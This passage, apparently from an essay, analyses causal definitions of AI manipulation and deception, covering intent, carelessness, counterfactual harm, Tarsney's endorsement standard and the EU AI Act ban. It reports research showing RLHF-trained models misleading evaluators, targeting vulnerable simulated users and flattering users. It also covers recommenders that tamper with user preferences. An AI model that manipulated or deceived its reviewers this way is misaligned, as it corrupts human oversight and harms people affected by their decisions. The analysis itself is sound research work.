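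This is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea, but it fixes a fault in how they identify the particular outcome an agent intends. In their account, it is the best outcome the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system that is rewarded when a user keeps watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system, though it can't make this happen. Under the older definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep, when it should be the cases where the user is awake.

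To avoid this, the newer definition guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the random terms. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. Choose a set of variables Y and, for each, the settings W in which it takes the value that π would have given it. The agent intends those values if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

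and if no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. When the user is asleep, nothing the system does affects whether the app keeps running, so the definition doesn't count that outcome as intended.

We can apply this test to the earlier judge who approves the software at a score of 6 or more and doesn't notice the tone, so the score is E + F. The forty-page argument scores 5 + 3 and the bare list of results scores 2 + 0. Suppose the AI knows all this and sends the argument. Would the list have worked just as well if part of the argument's effect had occurred whichever message the AI sent?

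| What the AI gets for free | Score with the bare list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Rejection |
| The argument's effect on mood and fatigue (F = 3) | 5 | Rejection |
| The argument's effect on understanding (E = 5) | 5 | Rejection |
| Both effects | 8 | Approval |

Only the two effects together make the list as good as the argument, so the AI intends both. Both path-specific effects for this judge were zero, so an AI can intend to use two routes even when neither alone would change the verdict.

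Now suppose the argument is a little clearer and gives E = 6. The list would then win approval if the judge understood as much as the argument would have conveyed, so the AI doesn't need the judge to be tired. It therefore intends to inform the judge but not to tire them. This result is more sensible than the one oblique intent gave, because it distinguishes an advocate who relies on exhaustion from one whose thorough report happens to be exhausting.

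In both versions the AI also intends to win approval, as any advocate would. An account based on intent therefore still has to mention a path. On this account, the AI manipulates if it intends to win approval through F. The path is now part of what the AI intends, so the plan need not work. If the judge turned out to be immune to fatigue, the AI would still have intended to exploit fatigue.

However, the test can't tell us why an AI chose one message over another that works equally well. Suppose the AI could win approval with certainty either by flattering the judge or by explaining the test results, and it chooses flattery. The explanation is already just as good for the AI, so we don't need to guarantee any outcome to make it so. By this comparison, the AI doesn't intend anything by flattering the judge. Comparing flattery with silence can reveal an intention, but not why the AI chose flattery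 over the explanation.

Knowing what an AI believes and values is difficult, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of the definition, in which a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is fixed regardless of its actions. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that maximizes its expected utility under every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They also show that the graph allows an agent to intend an outcome exactly where it allows an instrumental control incentive.

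In one demonstration, researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, and carried on if the user mentioned an apple. We could run the same test in the judge example by telling the AI that the judge has already approved the software, or is already exhausted, and seeing whether the padding disappears. The system that draws sentences at random would carry on whatever we told it, so it has no intent.

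However, telling a model that an outcome already holds can affect its choice in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to harmlessness. Similarly, a model that stops padding its answers after hearing that the judge is tired may be doing so out of consideration for the judge.

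### Intent as one part of deception

Ward and colleagues define deception using structural causal games, which are causal models with several agents who each have decisions and utilities. As Sahbane and colleagues state the definition, a sender S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S doesn't believe it.

An agent believes a proposition, in the sense used here, if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still uses this behavioral definition because it avoids claims about an AI's mind and lets researchers test for belief by changing the input.

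Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the sender is weak. The sender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

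In equilibrium the sender always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating and suffering an attack. The three conditions then hold whenever the sender is weak:

- The sender intends to prevent the attack. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak sender would rather retreat and collect 3 points.
- The target falsely believes that the sender is strong. It holds back, as it would if it had seen strength, and would have attacked if it had seen weakness.
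- The sender doesn't believe that it is strong, since it would defend whatever it observed about itself.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. An AI that argues for approval regardless of the facts doesn't "believe" that the software is safe in this sense, even if it has checked the software and found it safe. In that case, the only reason the AI isn't deceiving the judge is that the judge's belief is true.

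This is also why the definition of deception can't serve as a definition of manipulation. An AI that flatters a judge into approving safe software hasn't deceived the judge about safety. An AI that wears a judge down until the judge would approve even software they had seen fail hasn't done so either, because that judge no longer has a belief about safety in the behavioral sense. And when the AI does deceive the judge, the definition doesn't distinguish between doing so with a misleading argument and doing so with a soothing tone.

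### Manipulating without meaning to

People often manipulate others without planning to. Marcia Baron, in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), borrows the legal idea of a guilty mind and argues that a manipulator may intend to get someone to do something but be merely reckless about how. Someone who sulks until a friend gives in may want only the friend's company, and never think about whether sulking is a fair way to get it.

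The philosopher Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she would like. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty and seem meant to, but Joan has no conscious intention of causing guilt. Manne thinks Joan can still be manipulating them. One could reply that Joan's intention is unconscious. The behavioral test is useful here because we can ask whether the gifts would get smaller if her relatives began to call every week, without relying on what Joan would admit to herself.

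Klenk drops the requirement that manipulators intend to mislead or harm. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes them as careless, in that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This resembles Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true. Klenk counts an influence as manipulative if it fails either of two conditions. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. The second is that the chosen method does reveal reasons.

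The second conditional seems too strict. A doctor violates it by trying hard to explain a diagnosis and only confusing the patient, but that is hardly manipulation. Of the two conditionals, only the second passes the fixed-message test, because it concerns the method's effect on the target, whereas the first concerns the influencer's choice.

Carelessness is an attractive criterion for AI because it needn't involve a mind. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, though nobody wanted to exhaust the customers. Klenk argues that the idea, now renamed "indifference", can apply to a message's *function* (what it is there to do) as well as to someone's motive. Jessica Pepp and colleagues had already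 discussed in 2022 whether machines might manipulate in a looser sense that doesn't require intentions.

### Selection for effectiveness

Klenk suggests that the conditionals lend themselves to causal modeling, but the first needs revision. Suppose an AI chooses messages only to win agreement, and it faces a careful judge. It sends a clear explanation because nothing else would persuade this judge. If the explanation hadn't revealed reasons, the judge would have rejected it, so the AI would have sent something else. The AI therefore satisfies the first conditional, even though Klenk wants to call such a sender careless.

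The repair is to hold effectiveness fixed. For each message m that the AI could send, let V be the chance that it wins agreement and R be 1 if it reveals reasons and 0 if it doesn't. The AI selects for effectiveness regardless of reasons if its choice depends on V and if, for every value v,

$$P(A=m \mid do(R_m=1, V_m=v)) = P(A=m \mid do(R_m=0, V_m=v))$$

Under this equation, changing whether a message reveals reasons, while keeping it equally persuasive, doesn't change how likely the AI is to send it. The system that draws sentences at random also satisfies the equation, but its choice doesn't depend on V, so it isn't selecting for anything.

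Suppose a clear draft would persuade 70% of judges and a padded one 75%. An AI that selects for effectiveness sends the padded draft, while one that considers only drafts that reveal reasons sends the clear one. If the judges were better rested and accepted the clear draft 80% of the time and the padded one 60%, both AIs would send the clear draft, and we could not tell them apart by reading it. But only the first AI would consider an equally persuasive draft that revealed no reasons. The condition on why the message was chosen also covers a case that the test for intent misses, because it classifies an AI that is indifferent between flattery and an equally effective explanation as careless.

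This makes carelessness a kind of path condition after all, but on the paths that lead to the message. Whether a draft reveals reasons may affect the AI's choice directly or through the draft's persuasiveness. If the AI is careless, it affects the choice only through persuasiveness.

### What training on approval selects for

Training on human approval can select messages in this way without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of rewarding a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted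 wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18.3 points for programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry", because the developers hadn't asked for it.

Later that year, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, showed that models can also learn *whom* to manipulate. The researchers trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well towards everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that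 this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens to real people.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. For *Moloch's Bargain*, published that October, Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

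No designer intended the result in any of these cases, but it is harder to say whether the models did. If we change how evaluators respond and train a model again, its messages will change, so the training process depends on effects, as the second system's choice of sentence did. But a finished model may only be repeating habits that once earned reward, in which case it would keep padding its answers even for a judge who dislikes padding. Williams and colleagues' models were closer to intending something, since they adjusted their tactics to each user, but even that could be a learned association between a type of user and a type of reply. To find out, we would have to guarantee the user's approval and see whether the model drops the tactic.

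Carelessness fits these cases without an answer to that question, because the reward depended on approval, whatever had produced it. But it also fits many others. A model trained in the same way by evaluators who caught every error would learn to give sound arguments, yet the process that produced it would be just as indifferent to reasons. Klenk recognizes that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones. One of Klenk's suggestions points to a narrower test, which compares what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. The difference would be small or absent for the model with strict evaluators and large for Wen and colleagues' models. Working out what the system would have written still requires a standard for good reasons.

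## Harm and the choice of a comparison

On a harm-based account, a message is manipulative if its influence leaves someone worse off. We can then test for manipulation by looking at what happens to people after the judge decides, without needing a standard for good reasons.

The judge's diagram already includes the consequences Y, which depend on the verdict J and the facts T. It needs one more variable, B, for how well off the hospital's patients are as a result. The message affects the patients through J → Y → B, whether it won the verdict through E, F or W. Suppose a soothing tone wins approval for two programs, and only one has a bug that wipes hospital records. The tone worked on the judge in the same way both times but harmed patients only once. Harm is therefore a causal condition on what follows the verdict, and not on the paths into the judge. (A message can also harm the judge directly.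 Someone who loses a night's sleep over forty pages is worse off whatever the verdict.)

Someone has to decide how to measure B, because the arrows don't determine it. For example, how many lost records would outweigh a month's delay in releasing software that speeds up treatment? "Worse off" is also a comparison, so the model needs a baseline, which is the alternative situation we compare with the patients' actual one.

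### Worse off than what?

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from a definition popular among philosophers, that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the first treatment kills nobody. The second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

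Survival rates can't show this difference, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. A structural causal model can represent it by keeping the random terms, which stand for this particular patient, and changing only the treatment. In the judge's notation, the harm that message a does compared with an alternative a\* is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ B_{a^*} - B_a\} \mid \text{what actually happened}\big]$$

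Taking the maximum with zero means that a case counts as harm only if the alternative would have been better. Swapping the two terms gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected welfare. An AI that maximizes average welfare would therefore accept a message that harms ten more patients if it helps ten others by the same amount. To make an AI averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm, h, from its utility.

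The original definition compares an action with its absence, but Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose a default action to compare it with. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. If she owes him nothing, the default is to keep the clubs, and she has failed to benefit him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and she has harmed him. The choice of default therefore depends partly on what people owe one another.

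### Four baselines for one argument

Suppose the hospital software does lose records, and the AI argues that it is safe. Out of 100 similar judges who read the argument, 60 approve the software. With invented numbers, four possible baselines are:

| Baseline | Approvals out of 100 | Difference the argument makes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sends nothing | 10 | 50 more |
| The AI sends a default message, the bare list of test results | 30 | 30 more |
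| The judges' opinions before they read anything | 50 | 10 more |
| What would have happened without the AI | 70 | 10 fewer |

Few judges would approve if the AI sent nothing, because they expect a report and would take its absence as a bad sign. Many would approve if there were no AI, because the developers would have sent a very persuasive salesperson. Every approval exposes patients to the bug, so the argument causes harm compared with the first three baselines and prevents harm compared with the fourth.

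Comparing the argument with silence makes sense if the AI has no duty to speak. But under this baseline silence never counts as harmful, even when an AI whose job is to report bugs says nothing about one it has found. The honest list of test results would also count as harmful here, because it leads to 20 more approvals than silence does.

A default message avoids this if we can agree on what the AI ought to send, but then sending that message can never count as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to default actions for this reason in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case but use no treatment as the default, because they want to know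 what the drug did, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do. So the right default depends on the question being asked, even within a single case.

We can easily measure the judges' initial opinions by asking the judges before they read the argument. But if we use those opinions as the baseline, we attribute to the AI changes that would have happened anyway. If a newspaper reports the bug while the judges are still reading, approvals will fall, and the argument will look less harmful than it was.

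Comparing the argument's effect with what would have happened without the AI removes that problem, but makes the standard depend on who would otherwise have done the persuading. An AI that replaces a ruthless salesperson could mislead many judges and still count as protecting patients. This baseline is also the hardest to estimate, since nobody observes what the salesperson would have achieved.

### When another AI would have won the same verdict

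Let B be 1 if the hospital keeps its records and 0 if it loses them. An AI sends the judge a misleading argument on Monday. The judge approves the software, and the hospital loses its records. A second AI had an equally misleading argument ready to send on Tuesday if the judge hadn't approved the software by then, and that argument would have succeeded too.

If the first AI had sent nothing, B would still have been 0, so the formula gives a harm of 0 − 0 = 0. The second AI never sent its argument, so it did no harm either. Neither AI is therefore to blame under a simple test of what would otherwise have happened, even though a misleading argument led to the loss.

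Beckers and colleagues discuss an example of preemption from Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack surely harmed him, although the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

Both groups of researchers solve the problem by holding part of the actual situation fixed. The second AI in fact stayed silent. If we keep it silent and remove the first AI's message, the judge rejects the software and the hospital keeps its records, so the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

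They differ over who decides what to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen paths, so the modeler can leave out the path from the first AI's message to the second AI's decision. Beckers and colleagues think this gives the modeler too much freedom. In their own definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's welfare is below a default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To show this, we may hold any set of other variables at their actual values.

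The default here is a level of welfare, not an action. With this default, a failure to benefit someone can be a harm in some settings and not in others. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in a country where waiters can expect tips, but not in one where they can't. The allergic reaction also counts as a harm, because the patient ends up below the default even though the doctor followed the guidelines.

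Richens and colleagues reply that this definition blames too many people. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have worked, so by this definition the officer harmed the soldier by staying put, even though no rescue could actually have succeeded.

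They also object to measuring harm against a default level of welfare. If a thief takes some money and a kind colleague replaces it, the victim is back at the default, so by this definition the thief did no harm. Similarly, an AI that misled a hospital into a ruinous purchase would count as doing no harm if an insurer covered the whole loss.

The causal model doesn't always determine which comparison to make. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from stealing $2. They compare this with someone who shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but many people would say that only the thief harmed Bob. Similarly, an AI might flatter a judge into approving slightly faulty software because a rival is about to win approval for something much worse. Whether the flattery counts as harm depends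 on whether we consider only the approval it caused or also the worse approval it prevented.

### What the judge would endorse

Another approach lets the person the AI addresses set the standard. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes that a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what that person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to have the same effect on the person's beliefs.

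The person endorses a choice for their actual situation, and this choice may differ from the one they would make if fully informed. A fully informed judge would not need more tests, but might still advise the real judge to order some.

For beliefs, Tarsney uses the person's initial opinion as the baseline. Suppose the judge initially thinks the software is 60% likely to be safe, and would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions. The judge starts 10 points away from that estimate, so a message is deceptive if it tends to leave the judge farther from it.

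| Estimate after the message | Distance from 70% | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | Yes |
| 62% | 8 points | No |
| 78% | 8 points | No |
| 95% | 25 points | Yes |

The last message moves the judge in the right direction but overshoots. The message that leaves the judge at 78% also overshoots, but it isn't deceptive because the judge still ends up closer to 70% than before. An AI can therefore exaggerate without being deceptive, especially to people who start out badly wrong. If a judge started at 10% and would endorse 50%, an AI could push their estimate up to 90% without deceiving them.

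For choices, Tarsney's baseline is instead what the person would have chosen if the speaker hadn't intervened. Suppose the judge is about to read an accurate news report that would lower the estimate from 60% to 30%, and would endorse both the lower estimate and rejecting the software. The AI persuades the judge to ignore the report, so the estimate stays at 60% and the judge approves the software. The AI didn't deceive the judge, because it left the judge's initial belief unchanged. But it did manipulate the choice, because the judge would otherwise have rejected the software.

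The definition passes the fixed-message test because it doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or intentions. Tarsney argues that it is controversial whether AI systems have them, and that an AI that can talk people into dangerous choices is a threat either way. The definition also places no condition on how the judge reaches a verdict. If flattery leads the judge to a verdict that the judge would endorse, the flattery isn't manipulative with respect to that verdict.

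Tarsney rejects a standard based on people's actual welfare because it would permit paternalism, or overriding people's judgment for their own good. Under such a standard, an AI could hide evidence of side effects so that people kept a justified belief that vaccines are safe, or exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get people to exercise. Someone would also have to decide what was good for everyone, and in practice that would probably be AI developers or regulators. Researchers could roughly recreate semi-ideal conditions, which don't require people to reason well, and see what people conclude.

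Limiting the judge to information available to humanity has a drawback for safety reviews. If only the AI knows about the bug, the judge might endorse approval even under semi-ideal conditions, and an AI that hid the bug would pass the test. We could fix this by giving the judge everything the AI knows, but we would need some way to find out what that is. The judge's values could also be at fault. If the judge would approve dangerous software for a promotion, even after careful thought, a standard based on that judge's approval would not protect the patients.

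Measurement is also laborious. Researchers would have to find out what people think or choose before hearing from the AI, what they think or choose afterward, and what they endorse after a thorough investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He therefore proposes collecting a limited amount of such data and using it to train "defensive systems", which would add missing context to what other AI systems write. For one important software release, though, a hospital could give a few reviewers the full records and a week to study them.

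### Manipulation that helps

Suppose the AI flatters the judge into approving software that is safe, and patients benefit. It seems natural to say that the AI manipulated the judge and the result happened to be good. If manipulation required harm, the AI wouldn't have manipulated the judge, and Gorin's phrase "paternalistic manipulation" would be a contradiction.

Counting the judge's loss of control over the decision as a harm would not give us an independent test for manipulation. A sound argument can also change a judge's decision, and we don't normally think that it takes away the judge's control. To count only the right cases as harm, we would first need to know which influences were manipulative, which is what we wanted to use harm to determine.

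If an AI exaggerates the benefits of exercise and someone takes up running, the person might endorse the running but not the exaggerated belief. Under Tarsney's definitions, the AI's statement is then deceptive about the benefits without being manipulative with respect to the choice.

Nudges raise a further problem with the baseline. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without much changing the options or incentives, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Because the cafeteria has to put something at eye level, every arrangement has some influence, and none can serve as a neutral baseline. An AI that reports twenty test results likewise has to put one of them first. Suppose the report gets 40 approvals out of 100 when the only failed test comes first and 70 when it comes last. We could compare each approval rate with the average over random orders, or with the rate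 for the order experts consider clearest. The same report could count as harmful by one baseline and not by the other.

Harm can also occur without manipulation. An honest AI might report that the software passed every test, explain what the tests could and couldn't detect, and persuade a careful judge. If the software has a bug that nobody could have found, the report leaves patients worse off than if the AI had said nothing. Harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

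### Intent and harm together

Perhaps manipulation requires both intent and harm. This plausibly describes con artists, but to apply it to an AI, we have to specify what the AI must intend.

Requiring the AI to intend the *harm* would exclude almost every case of interest. The AI in the judge's diagram gains only from the verdict, so it can't intend to harm patients in Ward and colleagues' sense, no matter how many records the hospital loses.

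The more useful version requires the AI to intend to *influence the verdict*, and requires the influence to leave someone worse off than the baseline. It gives these results:

| Case | Intends to win approval? | Harms patients? | Intent plus harm | More natural description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery for unsafe software | Yes | Yes | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A true sentence picked at random, for unsafe software | No | Yes | Not manipulation | Accident |
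| Flattery for safe software | Yes | No | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| A sound argument for software with an undetectable bug | Yes | Yes | Manipulation | Persuasion |

Requiring both intent and harm excludes accidents, such as the random sentence, and successful advocacy that hurts nobody. But this combined criterion still misclassifies the last two cases. Intent concerns why the AI chose the message, and harm concerns what happened after the verdict, so neither condition depends on how the message influenced the judge. If a sound argument replaced the flattery and the goal and outcome stayed the same, the criterion would classify the case the same way.

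The result also depends on luck. If the AI flatters the judge in the same way on two days, but the software is unsafe only on the second, the flattery counts as manipulation only on the second. Considering reasonably foreseeable harm instead of actual harm would reduce this problem. But the sound argument would still count as manipulation if the AI knew there was some risk of an undetected bug and argued honestly that the risk was worth taking. To exclude that case, we need a condition on how the message affected the judge's decision-making.

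### The EU's ban as a causal chain

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act includes such a condition. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system when a series of steps connects a technique to serious harm:

| Step in the ban | Place in the judge's diagram |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Part of the message, A |
| An appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision | Changes in E, F or W |
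| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | The verdict, J |
| Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The consequences, Y, and welfare, B |

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out the European Commission's interpretation of the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the manipulation ban unchanged. The EU's AI rules as a whole faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement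 test over lab incidents* (2026).

The European Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm, so the harm must result from the distorted decision. If the forty pages made the judge ill from exhaustion but the judge still rejected the software, the illness wouldn't count as harm under the ban, because no distorted decision caused it. Harm to other people counts, so the ban could apply when a safety reviewer is manipulated into an approval that harms patients. Barnhill's definition covers only the target's own interests, so it would exclude that case.

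A system falls under the ban if it has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior, so intent is enough for this step but isn't required. The European Commission applies the ban's word "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or "objectively aim" to do so, even if no human meant them to. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training on human feedback, much as Wen and colleagues' models did. Manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

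The ban is broader than the intent-plus-harm account because it covers unintended manipulation, but narrower because it requires an impaired decision. A sound argument for software with an undetectable bug shouldn't fall under the ban, because it helps the judge make an informed decision.

The ban still leaves out manipulation that helps people. The European Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They place it outside the ban because the long-term benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort, but they list it among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that aren't likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a well-being chatbot that pushed users to exercise without rest or water until they risked a heart attack, even if the provider only wanted to keep them healthy. Harm therefore determines whether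 a manipulative system is illegal, but it isn't part of what makes the system manipulative.

The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" also requires a baseline. The European Commission compares people's decisions with those they would normally have made without the manipulative techniques, so the relevant alternative for the judge is the same report without its soothing tone or misleading claims, rather than no report. Authorities would usually assess the effect on an average member of the group the system affects, but could consider a particular person if the manipulation was highly personalized. They would have to show only that the distortion was likely, not that it had already happened.

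However, a literal reading of the phrase raises the problem of preemption. The provider of the AI that misled the judge on Monday could argue that the second AI would have gotten the same approval on Tuesday, so the judge made no decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made. A court could reject this argument by holding fixed the fact that the second AI stayed silent, as both causal definitions of harm allow, but it is unclear from the wording of the ban whether the court should.

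## The characterization by Carroll and colleagues

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues ask when an AI system itself manipulates people although its designers never wanted it to, setting aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others. The EU's ban can cover such unplanned manipulation. Training on approval, clicks or watch time can produce systems that manipulate in this way, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. For example, a video service might steer people into a long series because those who have already spent hours on it are reluctant to stop. A language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating text from the internet.

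Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, how covertly it does so, and how much harm results. The first version of their paper, from March 2023, combines the first three into a definition, under which an AI system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person (or another agent) intentionally and covertly. The conference version from that autumn drops this definition and only surveys possible definitions. Tarsney, writing in January 2024, still quotes and criticizes the March wording.

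The definition leaves out harm, partly because nobody has settled which baseline to measure it against. Carroll and colleagues also think that some manipulation causes no harm measurable soon afterward. Political and commercial advertising, for example, may threaten people's autonomy without leaving them worse off in any obvious way. They accept that some helpful nudges therefore count as manipulation. One such nudge is making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations because few people bother to change a default.

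### An incentive to change the user

In this framework, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. The formal version is the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the system's decision through some variable to its utility. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a recommender system that chooses posts for a user. Today's posts affect the user's state tomorrow, and tomorrow's reward depends on that state. If the system maximizes the sum of its rewards, it has an incentive to make the user easier to please.

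They adapted this diagram from Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which explains why it needs a variable that the system never observes. In its example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The user's next action therefore depends on hidden opinions as well as recorded clicks, and the posts can change those opinions.

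This gives the system two ways to earn reward. It can recommend something the user already likes and get a click, which is what its designers want. Or it can recommend something that changes the user's opinions and collect more clicks later, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

They trained a simple learning algorithm to recommend 30 political posts in a row to simulated users, drawing on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed, based on some studies of social media, that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan. The algorithm first learned left-wing users' preferences, then showed them mostly right-wing posts. The users rarely clicked on these posts, but became keener on left-wing posts after seeing them. The algorithm exploited every kind of user except the centrist. Because the researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation,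 the result shows that an algorithm can learn to use such an effect, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real people.

Polarizing a user can increase total clicks, even if it requires first showing posts the user rarely clicks on. One of the simulated users clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and polarization can raise the 40% to at most 75%. Suppose ten right-wing posts are enough to reach this maximum. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while ten right-wing posts followed by twenty left-wing ones would get 16 (1 from the right-wing posts and 15 from the left-wing ones). Over only 15 posts, however, starting with ten right-wing posts would get 4.75 clicks, compared with 6 for showing only left-wing posts. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a system has more opportunities to manipulate if it optimizes over a longer period.

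An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. The system may have too little data or training to discover a manipulative strategy, or it may settle on another strategy that works fairly well. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it "exploits". A system exploits tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change people's preferences.

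An incentive is also not necessary for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine an untrained system with random initial settings that happens to change people's beliefs about some topic reliably and covertly. It has no objective, so it has no incentive to do anything. A more realistic example is a language model that has only learned to predict existing text. Its training reward depends on whether it predicted the next word, so influencing a reader doesn't affect that reward. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the model has no instrumental control incentive on any reader's beliefs or feelings, but it may still produce a guilt trip because people write guilt trips.

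Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect that a significant share of manipulative behavior will come from training incentives, so changing the incentives could prevent much of it.

### The definition as a conjunction

To write the definition as a set of causal conditions, let X be the part of the judge that the AI changes. This could be the grasp of reasons E, the non-reasons state F, or both. Let π be the AI's policy and V the objective that it acts as if it were pursuing, which may or may not be its actual reward U. Carroll and colleagues give the definition only in words, but one reasonable translation is

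$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V_{X_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]}_{\text{incentive}}\ \wedge\ \underbrace{\pi \text{ is best for } V,\ \text{but not if } A \text{ could not affect } X}_{\text{intent}}\ \wedge\ \underbrace{W = 0}_{\text{covertness}}$$

The incentive condition is the instrumental control incentive with V in place of U. It requires a path A → X → J → V, which runs through the judge to the AI's objective. If the developers start giving the AI the same reward whatever the verdict, the incentive from training disappears, but any given message still affects the judge as before.

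The intent condition concerns why the AI sends the messages it does. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as planning how the behavior will affect some objective, even if it does no actual planning. For example, they call a recommender that only looks up its answers in a fixed table manipulative if the table happens to influence everyone covertly in many different settings. Such a table would never change its answers, so it would fail Ward and colleagues' test for intent, which depends on what the system itself would do if the outcome were already guaranteed. The translation above depends instead on whether the same policy would still be the best way to pursue V.

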